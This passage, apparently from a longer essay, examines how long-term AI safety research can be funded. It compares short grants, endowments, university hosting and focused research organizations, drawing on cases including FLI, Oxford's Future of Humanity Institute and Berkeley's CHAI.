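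Payment in advance usually protects a team if its funder changes its mind, but here it left the team holding money that might belong to someone else. A team paid in arrears would have risked only the last two or three months of spending, but it would have had no savings to draw on while it looked for a new funder. Better-drafted grant agreements could not have provided the missing $90 million.

A recipient can at least look into where a funder's wealth comes from. MITRE, an American research nonprofit, and Our World in Data, a British publisher of statistics, had both decided months earlier not to go ahead with Future Fund grants, although neither would tell Financial Advisor why. An independent researcher with only one offer of money is less able to investigate and has more reason to accept. When their offers fell through, researchers in this position all had to turn to the field's few remaining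 funders at the same time.

### Why funders keep their grants short

A funder that commits money for ten years gives up the chance to spend it on something better. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its evaluators had chosen research areas partly because they knew them, and that its priorities would probably change. It said its 2025 call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. A funder in that position would be unwise to commit its budget through 2035. Open Philanthropy did recognise the problem that short commitments create for slow work, noting that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques.

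A simple example can give an estimate of the value of being able to stop a programme. Suppose a funder has £30 million, every programme costs £1 million a year, and one programme in four deserves ten years of support. If the funder commits to ten years at the start, it can afford three programmes and will fund an average of 0.75 good ones.

The funder could instead give three-year grants and continue a quarter of them for the remaining seven years. Each programme it starts then costs $3 + 0.25 \times 7 = 4.75$ million pounds on average, so the same budget starts about 6.3 programmes. If the year-three review identifies the good programmes perfectly, the funder finishes with about 1.6 of them, more than twice as many as with ten-year grants. If the review is no better than chance, it finishes with about 0.4, roughly half as many. Short grants produce more good programmes than ten-year grants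 once just under half of the continued programmes are good.

This leaves out anything useful that the discontinued teams produced, and any harm that the threat of review does to the research. But it suggests that the case for short grants is stronger in formal verification, where a reviewer in year three can inspect working software, than in agent foundations, where reviewers could struggle to continue the right programmes half the time.

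The timing of a renewal decision matters as well as its accuracy. A funder that reviews a five-year grant at the end of year three, and decides then whether to pay for years six to ten, keeps much of its freedom to redirect the money. If it says no, the team still has two years to finish what it can and look for another funder.

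## What does an endowment protect, and what does it cost?

A team funded by an endowment does not need to seek renewals, because the endowment's owner, usually a charity or a university, already has the capital. The owner spends a share of it each year, called the payout rate. For an American college, Taft's *Higher Education Endowments* gives 4% as a standard rate and 3% or less as a conservative one. An endowment that earns 4% a year above inflation and pays out 4% keeps its buying power, so it can pay out indefinitely.

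Once a programme is endowed, a funder can't end it by declining to renew a grant, but trustees or directors still choose the investments, set the payout and approve the budget. Unless the donor has limited their choices, they can move the programme's money elsewhere at their next budget meeting.

### What the trustees may change

A donor can limit how fast the trustees spend the money, what they spend it on, or both. *The Law of Endowments* (Dryburgh, 2017) calls an endowment "true" only if a donor created it. A board can also create a quasi-endowment by setting aside unrestricted money and limiting its own spending from it. A quasi-endowment offers less protection because the board can generally lift its own limit.

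In the United States, state laws based on a model act called UPMIFA govern when a charity may depart from a donor's terms. Adler & Colvin, Dryburgh's law firm, explains that the donor can release a restriction in writing. Without the donor's consent, a court can change a purpose that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful.

Courts have used this power for reasons that had little to do with the work a fund supported. In March 2024 a Missouri court let Webster University, which needed collateral to meet the terms of a loan, treat several restricted endowment funds as unrestricted (Faegre Drinker, *Missouri Court Allows University to Reclassify Restricted Endowment Funds Under UPMIFA*, 2024). A host in financial trouble may therefore be able to undo a restriction that the donor thought was permanent.

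The donor may also have nobody to speak for them. In an Iowa case, a Dr. Totton had left a scholarship fund for Black students, and the university asked a court to change it into one for first-generation students. It argued that a US Supreme Court ruling might have made the original terms unlawful. The state attorney general is supposed to protect the donor's wishes in such cases but, according to Cullen and Dykman's *Not So Fast*, was representing the university. The Iowa Supreme Court told the lower court to bring in an advocate for Totton's intentions. Even a living donor can have little power. JD Supra reports that when a donor to St. John's University in Minnesota objected to the way it ran his fellowship programme, an appeals court held that endowment funds are generally gifts, not contracts.

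A donor who wants to protect research therefore has to set the terms before giving the money. If the fund is for "AI safety", the trustees could switch from agent foundations to testing chatbots without asking a court. Restricting the fund to "agent foundations" would prevent this, but the trustees could still replace the team. To protect the team as well, the donor would have to name it in the gift or require long employment contracts.

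### The price of permanence

Suppose a programme spends £5 million a year, rising with inflation. At a 4% payout, a permanent endowment needs

$$\frac{£5\text{m}}{0.04} = £125\text{m}.$$

A spend-down fund is capital that the trustees spend to zero over a fixed period. If it also earns 4% above inflation and pays out at the end of each year for ten years, it needs

$$£5\text{m} \times \frac{1 - 1.04^{-10}}{0.04} \approx £40.6\text{m}.$$

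The formula adds up the money needed today to fund each of the ten payments. The last payment takes only about £3.4 million, because that money has ten years to grow.

A permanent endowment therefore costs about three times as much as guaranteed funding for ten years. The extra £84.4 million would grow to £125 million by the end of the tenth year, so all of it pays for work after that date. A donor interested only in the next ten years could instead use it to fund two more programmes of the same size.

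Both sums depend on the return, but the permanent endowment depends on it far more:

| Return above inflation | Capital for ten years | Capital for a permanent endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £47.4m | £500m |
| 2% | £44.9m | £250m |
| 4% | £40.6m | £125m |
| 6% | £36.8m | £83m |

A funder can plan a ten-year fund without relying on stock market forecasts. If the money were in very safe investments that beat inflation by only 1%, the fund would need about 17% more capital, while a permanent endowment would need to be four times as large.

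That extra 17% may be worth paying because the market could fall early. Suppose investments lose 30% just after the fund opens and then earn 4% a year as planned. The ten-year fund drops to £28.4 million. The team could keep spending £5 million a year and run out of money in the seventh year, or spend £3.5 million a year for the full ten years. The same fall after eight years would cost the fund only £2.8 million, because only two payments would remain.

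The permanent endowment drops to £87.5 million, and a 4% payout falls to £3.5 million. If the trustees apply the rate to the average value over three years, the budget falls in steps to about £4.5 million, £4 million and then £3.5 million, which gives the team some time to adjust. They could also keep paying £5 million, which is 5.7% of the reduced capital. California law presumes that spending is imprudent only above 7% of a three-year average, according to Adler & Colvin. At £5 million a year the money would last about 30 years, so the programme could easily finish if the trustees care more about it than about preserving the endowment.

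### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the largest gift of this kind in AI safety. It went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that contributions to FLI rose from under $0.5 million in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021. According to FLI's *Finances*, Buterin attached no conditions and has no formal or informal role in FLI's decisions, and part of the gift serves as an endowment.

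The Future of Life Institute lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021. In 2022 it lost another $150.8 million on its investments and gave $372.7 million to other charities, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year. Excluding the grants, its losses over the two years equalled about 41% of the contributions recorded in 2021.

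Some of the money seems to have gone to a sister charity, the Lightcone Foundation, formed in 2022. In its first year Lightcone received $162.6 million from related organisations and had $147.7 million left at the end, according to a tax filing copied by Siviq. All four of its directors also sat on FLI's board. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, nearly all of FLI's income. FLI spent $46.2 million that year and ended it with $4.3 million of its own, enough for about five weeks at the same rate.

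FLI spent about $16 million in 2023 and $17 million in 2024. The jump in 2025 would be hard to sustain from an ordinary endowment. If Lightcone had still held the $147.7 million it had at the end of 2022, its grant to FLI would have used up 31% of that in a year. Lightcone's holdings may have grown since. In 2022 it reported having neither a donor-restricted endowment nor a quasi-endowment. FLI is well protected from outside funders because people close to it control the money. A research programme that relied on FLI would have less protection, because no donor restriction prevents the board from spending the money on something else.

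Buterin has since complained that FLI shifted to cultural and political action. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he donated because of an earlier plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, and efforts to promote peace and better public reasoning. He says FLI explained the shift by saying that artificial general intelligence was getting closer and that it needed to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

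The five directors named in FLI's 2014 tax filing were all still there in 2024, so the same people who accepted the gift decided that the world had changed. They may well have been right. In 2025 FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than on its own staff, but it also gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities. A donor who disagrees with those choices can do little after an unconditional gift except say so in public.

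### Endowments that behave like ten-year funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can work well with people and one another. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation calls the commitment its "philanthropic endowment" and aims for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer.

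A 4% payout on $15 million would be $600,000 a year. The foundation's first two announced grants totalled more than that, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, and it now lists eleven staff, so it has almost certainly been spending capital, raising other money, or both. If it spent the original $15 million over ten years while earning a 4% return, it would have about $1.85 million a year, which looks much closer to what an organisation of this size needs.

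The larger of those two grants, $500,000, went to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that is developing game theory for advanced AI agents. The foundation's funder, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, planned to give the laboratory another $3 million directly, so the laboratory depended far more on the funder than on the foundation. The funder also has some influence within the foundation, because one of the six trustees is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

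The foundation has kept to its subject so far. Its mission statement has hardly changed since 2021, and three of the five people proposed as trustees that year still serve. In 2026 it launched a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The fund emphasizes safety more than the original mission did but still fits within it. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA are partners in the fund (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*), so the foundation still needs other funders despite its founding endowment.

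The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German centre for machine learning research in general, has a much larger gift with a fixed term. The Hector foundation agreed to give it €100 million over ten years, according to ELLIS (2022). The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million and promised to provide a building and administration. The foundation's money pays for "Hector Endowed ELLIS Fellowships", but it averages €10 million a year, while a permanent endowment of €100 million could pay only €4 million a year at 4%. Paying €10 million a year indefinitely at that rate would require an endowment of €250 million.

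The Hector foundation made its first pledge, of "up to" €100 million, in December 2020 (ELLIS, 2020). The agreement signed in January 2022 specified the full €100 million. If the foundation pays in instalments, the institute still depends on it to make each payment. The Max Planck Society's *A boost for artificial intelligence* notes that Hans-Werner Hector, who made his fortune as a co-founder of the software company SAP, founded and runs the foundation.

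The institute's purpose has stayed the same, which is easy because it is so broad. Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026), a retrospective by the regional research network, describes the institute much as the founders did, as a place to attract the best machine learning researchers and let them do pioneering work. The agreement promises researchers the greatest possible freedom. This protects a fellow who wants to spend ten years on one problem, but it does nothing to continue that work if the fellow loses interest or leaves.

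### Objections to locking up the money

A £125 million endowment spends £5 million in its first year and leaves the rest invested. If AI is an urgent danger, that looks like a poor use of most of the money. This objection is strong against a permanent endowment, particularly for someone who expects advanced AI soon, but weaker against a ten-year fund, which spends everything within the decade. A mathematical programme also cannot use £40 million in its first year, because new researchers take years to train. The donor can let trustees spend faster if the programme becomes able to use more money.

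Gifts in a single volatile asset are dangerous mainly when the recipient makes promises before selling. If the ten-year fund lost 41% at the start, as FLI did over two years, it would run out of money in its sixth year. The charity can avoid this by selling straight away and basing salaries on the proceeds instead of the value announced with the gift. A very large sale may drive down the price and bring in much less than that value, but the team will at least know how long its money will last.

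Trustees can drift from a founder's purpose even when they act in good faith, but tighter terms make it harder for them to adapt. Terms that held FLI to its 2021 plan might have reassured Buterin, but they might also have prevented the board from responding to faster progress in AI. A ten-year fund reduces both problems. The donor can fix the subject for ten years without guessing what will matter in fifty, and the first trustees may be able to serve for the whole period. The gift can also name a second charity to receive the remaining money if the first abandons the subject. This gives the second charity a reason to watch the first, which most donors would find hard to do themselves.

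The remaining objection is that no outside funder can stop a failing programme. Its trustees can, but they may like the researchers or be embarrassed to admit they backed the wrong idea. Researchers who never face a serious review also miss the feedback that, in Manso's model, people use to decide when to give up on a method. The donor could require outside scientists to review the programme in its fifth year. If they decide against it, the programme would get two years of funding to wind down, as the Howard Hughes institute provides. Any money saved should stay with the same subject, so that trustees cannot end a programme to pay for something they like better. In agent foundations, even outside reviewers might make the wrong decision. A spend-down fund at least limits the money lost if they wrongly let a programme continue, because the fund runs out on a known date.

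## Do universities and tenure shelter long research?

Oxford is about nine centuries old, and a donor can expect it to outlast a ten-year programme, but a university may still close the group running the programme. Universities also offer tenure, the most secure kind of research job, though it covers few of the people a programme needs.

### Who has tenure and who doesn't

An American university hires a junior academic for a fixed trial period, then either grants tenure or ends the appointment. Tenure gives its holder a post with no end date and a free choice of subject. A tenured mathematician could work on agent foundations for ten years without a result, and her department could not dismiss her for picking an unfashionable problem, though it might give her more teaching or a smaller pay rise.

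Tenure protects only the professor. She usually has to win grants to pay for engineers, computing and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorates). The administrators who process those grants work for the university, which can give them other duties or close her research centre while she keeps her job. A researcher who works mostly alone may lose little without this support, but a formal verification programme with six engineers would stop.

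The gap in security can be large. The Global Priorities Institute, in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, has advertised a four-year post for an experienced researcher (*Senior Research Fellow in Economics*) and a junior post lasting one or two years (*Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, 2020). One person would need three of the longer contracts in a row, or at least five of the shorter ones, to stay for a ten-year programme.

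### Research before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in July 2025) compares academics' work in the five years before tenure with their work in the five years after. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues matched staff lists from American universities with publication records for 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines, all of whom gained tenure between 2012 and 2015.

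On average, academics publish more each year until the year before tenure. Output then stays near its peak in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but falls in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. This change comes at tenure whether people get it six or fourteen years after their doctorates, so age alone cannot explain it. Laboratory scientists have bigger teams and more grant money, and their students and postdocs probably help sustain their output. Paper counts cannot show whether a mathematician who publishes less is working less or has turned to a harder problem.

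After tenure, a smaller share of people's papers also reach the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year, and the number of such papers generally drops too. Tripodi and colleagues think this fits the idea that the tenure decision pushes people to do their best work before it. Some of the fall may also come from how departments choose whom to keep. Suppose every candidate has an even chance of writing a highly cited paper in any five years, and departments promote only those who have just done so. Everyone promoted then has such a paper from the five years before tenure, but only about half will have one from the five years after, even if nobody's ability or effort changes.

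To measure novelty, Tripodi and colleagues looked at which journals a paper cites together. Each pair of journals gets a score

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{observed}} - n_{\text{expected}}}{\sigma},$$

where $n_{\text{observed}}$ is how often the pair appears together across the literature, $n_{\text{expected}}$ is how often it would do so by chance, and $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the chance figure. A paper counts as novel if at least a tenth or so of its pairs have scores below zero, which means that they are rarer than chance would produce. By this measure, people's work becomes more novel after tenure. The measure rewards unusual mixtures, though. A paper in agent foundations that joined logic to economics might well count as novel, while one that proved a surprising theorem from the logic literature alone would not.

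About two-thirds of the academics also took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one old topic. Nearly all kept at least one topic from before. When academics took up a new topic, their papers on it were more likely to be highly cited than their later papers on the old one, perhaps because the old topic was running out of good questions. This is encouraging about academics' judgement, but tenure protects a professor who leaves a long programme just as well as one who stays.

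Tripodi and colleagues compared their academics with several groups outside the tenure system, including people from similar doctoral programmes who had moved to Europe or joined American government laboratories. None of these groups had the same sharp change in output, which strengthens the link between tenure and the number of papers people write. The evidence on novelty is weaker. Novelty rises without an obvious break at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues say this does not show that tenure caused the rise. Some academics report feeling freer after tenure. In The Brown Daily Herald's *A ticking clock* (2024), the historian Lukas Rieppel says he had not felt he was holding back before tenure, but now feels much more able to try things that might not work.

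The Howard Hughes investigators, who had long appointments and generous research money, wrote more highly cited papers after they were appointed. The two studies use different comparisons, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but job security and research money seem to work better together.

A new assistant professor who starts a ten-year programme will face the tenure decision partway through, when the programme may have produced few results. Someone who starts just after getting tenure avoids this problem.

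### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the technology entrepreneur James Martin had given the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for a few researchers for three years. The institute outlasted that funding and ran for almost nineteen years.

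The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes its early years. Sandberg joined in January 2006, when Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly under a project that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. They produced what the project required and used the security it gave them to work on questions they cared about more. But the institute had too little unrestricted funding, so it had to pursue academic grants and do some work that its members thought less important. Outside academics also sat on its appointment panels, which made it harder to hire people whose work did not look like ordinary philosophy.

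The institute could still change direction. By about 2010 its members thought enhancement mattered less than artificial intelligence and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. A funder that had paid for a fixed plan on human enhancement might have objected to these changes.

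Sandberg lists the institute's main sources of money:

| Funder | Period or year of award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting and extending the institute |
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Donations |
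| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | AI safety research |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Unrestricted |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted |

The first four rows come to about £4.2 million over roughly eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's second grant was more than three times that total, and was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. With this money the institute set up teams on biological risks and AI governance, paid for doctoral students, and started a two-year programme for young researchers. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

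### Money in the bank and nobody to hire

Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Bostrom could decide what his staff studied, but because the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, he needed the faculty to employ them and to accept new grants. Sandberg says that the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then stopped the institute from hiring at all.

Staff once counted 308 emails that they had to read or write before they could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Early in the pandemic, an FHI researcher named Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for this, but his team never expanded the project. According to Ough, accepting the money proved too difficult, partly because it would have been used to hire software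 engineers from outside the university.

In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. A freeze like this can close a group without dismissing anyone. If 40 people have three-year contracts with evenly spaced end dates and the host stops hiring and renewing, about 13 people leave each year and everyone has gone in three years, however much money the group has. The institute shrank more slowly because it could sometimes negotiate exceptions, but by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. The AI governance team, once its largest, had already left Oxford to become an independent organisation.

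The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this annoyed the university. A funder can usually stop a programme by withholding money, but Open Philanthropy wanted this one to continue and could not make the university employ people.

Bostrom and his colleagues considered moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, hiring a chief executive to take over its management, or leaving the university. None of these plans worked out. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

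In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, one of its researchers, learned of the closure in March from a university IT worker who came to tell him he had to return his computer.

### Why the faculty gave up on it

Oxford has explained the decision only in general terms. A spokesperson says in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to continue the institute's work. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, its lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. In a statement to the Guardian, Bostrom himself blamed a growing "pressure to conform".

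The faculty had some grounds for complaint, because the institute was difficult to host. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. They forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a visitor, and the faculty kept paying for it. These offences were trivial, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". It had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, says that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. A philosophy faculty could reasonably ask why its few administrators should spend their time on someone else's project.

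Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it set back the institute's dealings with the administration by about a year.

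A much more public dispute began in January 2023, when Bostrom published an email that he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, at the age of 23. He had learned that a critic was about to publish it. In the email he wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He repudiated the email and apologised, but some of his staff disliked the apology. Critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a moral priority, was motivated by eugenics. When the institute closed, Cherwell repeated the accusation in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed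 his apology was sincere.

The institute had links to Sam Bankman-Fried, so the collapse of FTX a few months before the email appeared had also damaged its reputation. But neither scandal seems to have begun the breakdown, because the faculty imposed its freeze in 2020, before Cotton-Barratt's letter, the collapse of FTX or the publication of the email. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him. The scandals may still have made it harder for anyone at Oxford to argue for saving the institute.

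The suspension also exposed how much the institute depended on one person. Throughout the investigation, the university forbade Bostrom to contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. When his staff asked about their future, the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director.

The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute in the same faculty, also closed, in July 2025, after seven years. It studied philosophy, economics and psychology, and its researchers published widely in academic journals. In 2024, Ough had pointed to it as a comparable group that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. The institute gives no reason for the closure on its website, so it may have had nothing to do with the faculty. But the closure weakens the idea that the Future of Humanity Institute would have been safe if it had behaved more like its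 neighbours.

### What Sandberg would do differently

Sandberg loved the institute, and he warns that his history of it is biased and incomplete. His list of its failures is more credible because he is criticizing his own side. He thinks the institute spent too little effort on university politics and several times offended other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would read its messages. He also thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

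He still defends its short contracts. Dismissing people was almost impossible at Oxford, so the institute hired for two or three years at a time and could take chances on unusual candidates. By his estimate, it offered about 30% of them an extension. At that rate, about three of ten people hired on three-year contracts would remain in the fourth year. This turnover suited an institute that explored many new subjects and handed them on to others, but it would be much less suitable for a formal verification team, where skill builds slowly. Short contracts also made the institute easier to close, because the faculty only had to let them expire.

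Strong job protection may be part of the problem, because a university that can rarely dismiss permanent staff has good reason to create few permanent posts and put everyone else on short contracts.

Sandberg mainly advises funders that long-term money with few restrictions on its subject is more valuable than a large sum. The institute's history partly supports this. It did much of its most influential work on a few hundred thousand pounds a year, and received its largest grant when its host was least able to spend it. But ten years of guaranteed funding would not have lifted the freeze. By 2020 the institute already had more money than it could use, and it needed the right to appoint its own staff.

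Oxford sheltered the institute for about fifteen years before becoming an obstacle. In that time a tiny group took up subjects that many academics found ridiculous, and some of its work continued for more than ten years. A 2007 workshop on copying the human brain into a computer led to a research plan in 2008 and a follow-up meeting in 2023, which many of the original participants attended. The institute did this without an endowment and with an initial promise of only three years.

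### A professor's centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to make AI systems that are provably beneficial to people. Its founder and director, Stuart Russell, is a full professor of computer science, a rank that carries tenure at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the funder gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, partly because it expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a field.

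Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records that Open Philanthropy then added $200,000 over two years for students and postdocs. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with another five-year grant, of $11,955,246 according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This raised the average yearly sum from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million. The renewal came about seven months before the first grant's five years were up, so the centre did not have to cut staff while it waited for a decision. The two large grants, counted from their award dates, covered nearly nine and a half years with one renewal.

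The centre has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 95% of the money from the three sources that EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists up to June 2022. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, Russell's tenure would have let him continue his own research, but he would have had to find other money for the people working with him.

Most of those people are supposed to leave anyway. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) counts 32 papers by the centre's students in the year to April 2023. Four students finished their doctorates and went to Google's AI company DeepMind, a new safety research company called FAR.ai, a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University and a postdoc post at Berkeley. This spreads the centre's ideas and trains new leaders, as Open Philanthropy hoped, but it is less useful to a programme whose members must work together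 for ten years. Russell can pursue a long question by giving each student a part of it, as long as each part is small enough for a thesis.

CHAI also fits its host far better than the Oxford institute did. It sits within Berkeley's main AI laboratory, under a professor of the subject, and produces doctorates and conference papers, which any computer science department already values. Its students are Berkeley students, so they need no exception to the hiring rules. Two cases cannot prove that this fit made the difference, but a centre that produces what its host already values is presumably easier to defend to busy administrators.

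Russell gives the centre most of its standing. In one year he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and advised governments in Europe, North America and Asia. If he left, Berkeley could give his post to someone with other interests, since tenure belongs to the professor and does not tie the post to a subject. The centre had other affiliated academics, including four who joined that year, but an affiliate with a separate laboratory may not want to take over another person's budget and students. A funder could reduce this risk by asking a centre to have two tenured professors share its leadership from the start.

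### What a university costs

Universities usually keep part of a grant as overhead, to pay for buildings, libraries and administration. If the charge is 25% of a project's direct costs, a £5 million grant pays for £4 million of research. An independent group would have to spend some of the remaining £1 million on rent and accountants anyway. The charge is poor value if the university has too few administrators to process the group's appointments.

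Pay is harder to adjust. The four-year post for an experienced economist at the Global Priorities Institute paid between £41,526 and £49,553 a year, and the one- or two-year junior post began at £29,176. AI companies can offer people with similar skills much more. The Future of Humanity Institute received generous donations, but Ough notes that these did not solve the problem because new staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales. Some of its administrators could have had far better-paid corporate jobs, and one sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. A programme that relies on such devotion may struggle to replace people who leave.

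Hiring can be slow even when nobody obstructs it. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021), candidates complete a questionnaire, a research proposal of up to 1,000 words, a work task and an interview. The institute hoped to notify shortlisted candidates within a month of the closing date and interview them after that. This is a careful way to choose someone for several years. The longer delays at the Future of Humanity Institute came from getting permission to hire at all, and from rules that made it nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose home subject was not philosophy.

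Finally, people on short contracts are under pressure to publish. The institute produced 40 journal papers in its first twenty months, and Sandberg admits that its members may have written a fair number of them to satisfy grant requirements. A student in agent foundations who resists this pressure and spends four years on a hard question may finish with nothing to publish.

A donor who wants a university's advantages can settle some of these matters before giving the money. The agreement could state how many people the programme may employ and for how long, and reserve part of the gift for an administrator who works only for the programme. It could also let the donor move the unspent balance elsewhere if the host stops hiring for more than, say, six months. Oxford's philosophers might have refused such terms in 2018, but the £13.3 million could then have gone to a host willing to accept them.

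## Can a focused research organization carry a long programme?

A donor who doubts that a university will keep employing a team can instead fund a focused research organization (FRO), a new, time-limited nonprofit, to employ it. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020. In 2021, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, an American nonprofit that creates FROs and acts as their parent organization.

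According to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025), a focused research organization (FRO) usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million, and three to seven years to produce a tool, dataset or method that a whole field can use. Convergent looks for work that needs more engineering than a university laboratory can organise, but that companies have little reason to fund because anyone can use the results. One of its FROs, E11 Bio, is trying to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

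Each team also has to plan for what happens when it closes. Its product may pass to a permanent foundation, a government or a company, and Convergent urges founders to work out early which would bring it the most users.

If an FRO employs 20 people for five years on $35 million, each year of one person's work costs

$$\frac{\$35\text{m}}{20 \times 5} = \$350{,}000.$$

This figure covers equipment, computing, rent and management as well as pay. It varies a good deal within Convergent's ranges. Thirty people for seven years on $50 million would cost about $238,000 each per year, while ten people for three years on $20 million would cost about $667,000 each per year.

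### Who can stop an FRO

The Future of Humanity Institute had money it could not spend because the university faculty it belonged to controlled its hiring. A focused research organization does its own hiring, and its staff have no students to teach and no other projects to work on, so a head of department can't move them to different work.

A focused research organization should also have most of its money at the start. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Rodriques says the original guideline was to fund five years in advance. Convergent now tries to secure as much of the budget as it can before launch, ideally from several funders who share the project's aims, and deals with those funders on the team's behalf.

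An FRO that starts with less than it needs has much weaker protection. If it needs $35 million, has raised $25 million and spends $7 million a year, the money will last a little over three and a half years. If raising the rest takes a year, its leaders must start in the middle of the third year, when they may have a prototype but few users. Marblestone and colleagues found that raising money midway is especially hard.

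They would like to start some projects with only enough money to attempt the first difficult problems. This could save a funder from spending $35 million on an idea that a few million would have shown to be impractical. But it would also replace a five-year commitment with a short grant and a chance of renewal.

Some FROs have a planned go/no-go point, when the team and its backers check whether the project still makes sense and may decide to abandon it. Convergent sits on the FROs' boards and can help to replace executives or change a project's long-term strategy, so it has much of the power over an FRO that a university has over an institute. But running FROs is Convergent's main work, so it is less likely than a philosophy faculty to regard one as a distraction.

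Convergent also has to satisfy its own funders. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it $1.1 million for two years of general support, according to Good Ventures' *Convergent Research* (2025). An FRO funded for five years may therefore depend on a parent that has to replace some of its own funding sooner.

Rodriques wants FROs to publish and talk to funders often, because the feedback helps them improve. He strongly disagrees with some founders, who assume that secure funding lets them forget about both and concentrate on research. His advice fits Manso's findings on feedback, as long as people do not lose their jobs over an early failure.

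Hiring has been easier than Convergent's founders feared. FROs have recruited university department chairs, former leaders of large projects at other institutes and people who helped found major corporate research laboratories, despite offering no prospect of tenure or valuable shares. But Marblestone and colleagues say FROs must work hard to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid posts. That is a bigger problem for AI safety than for ocean science, since many of the people a safety project needs could work for an AI company.

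### Why fixed milestones failed

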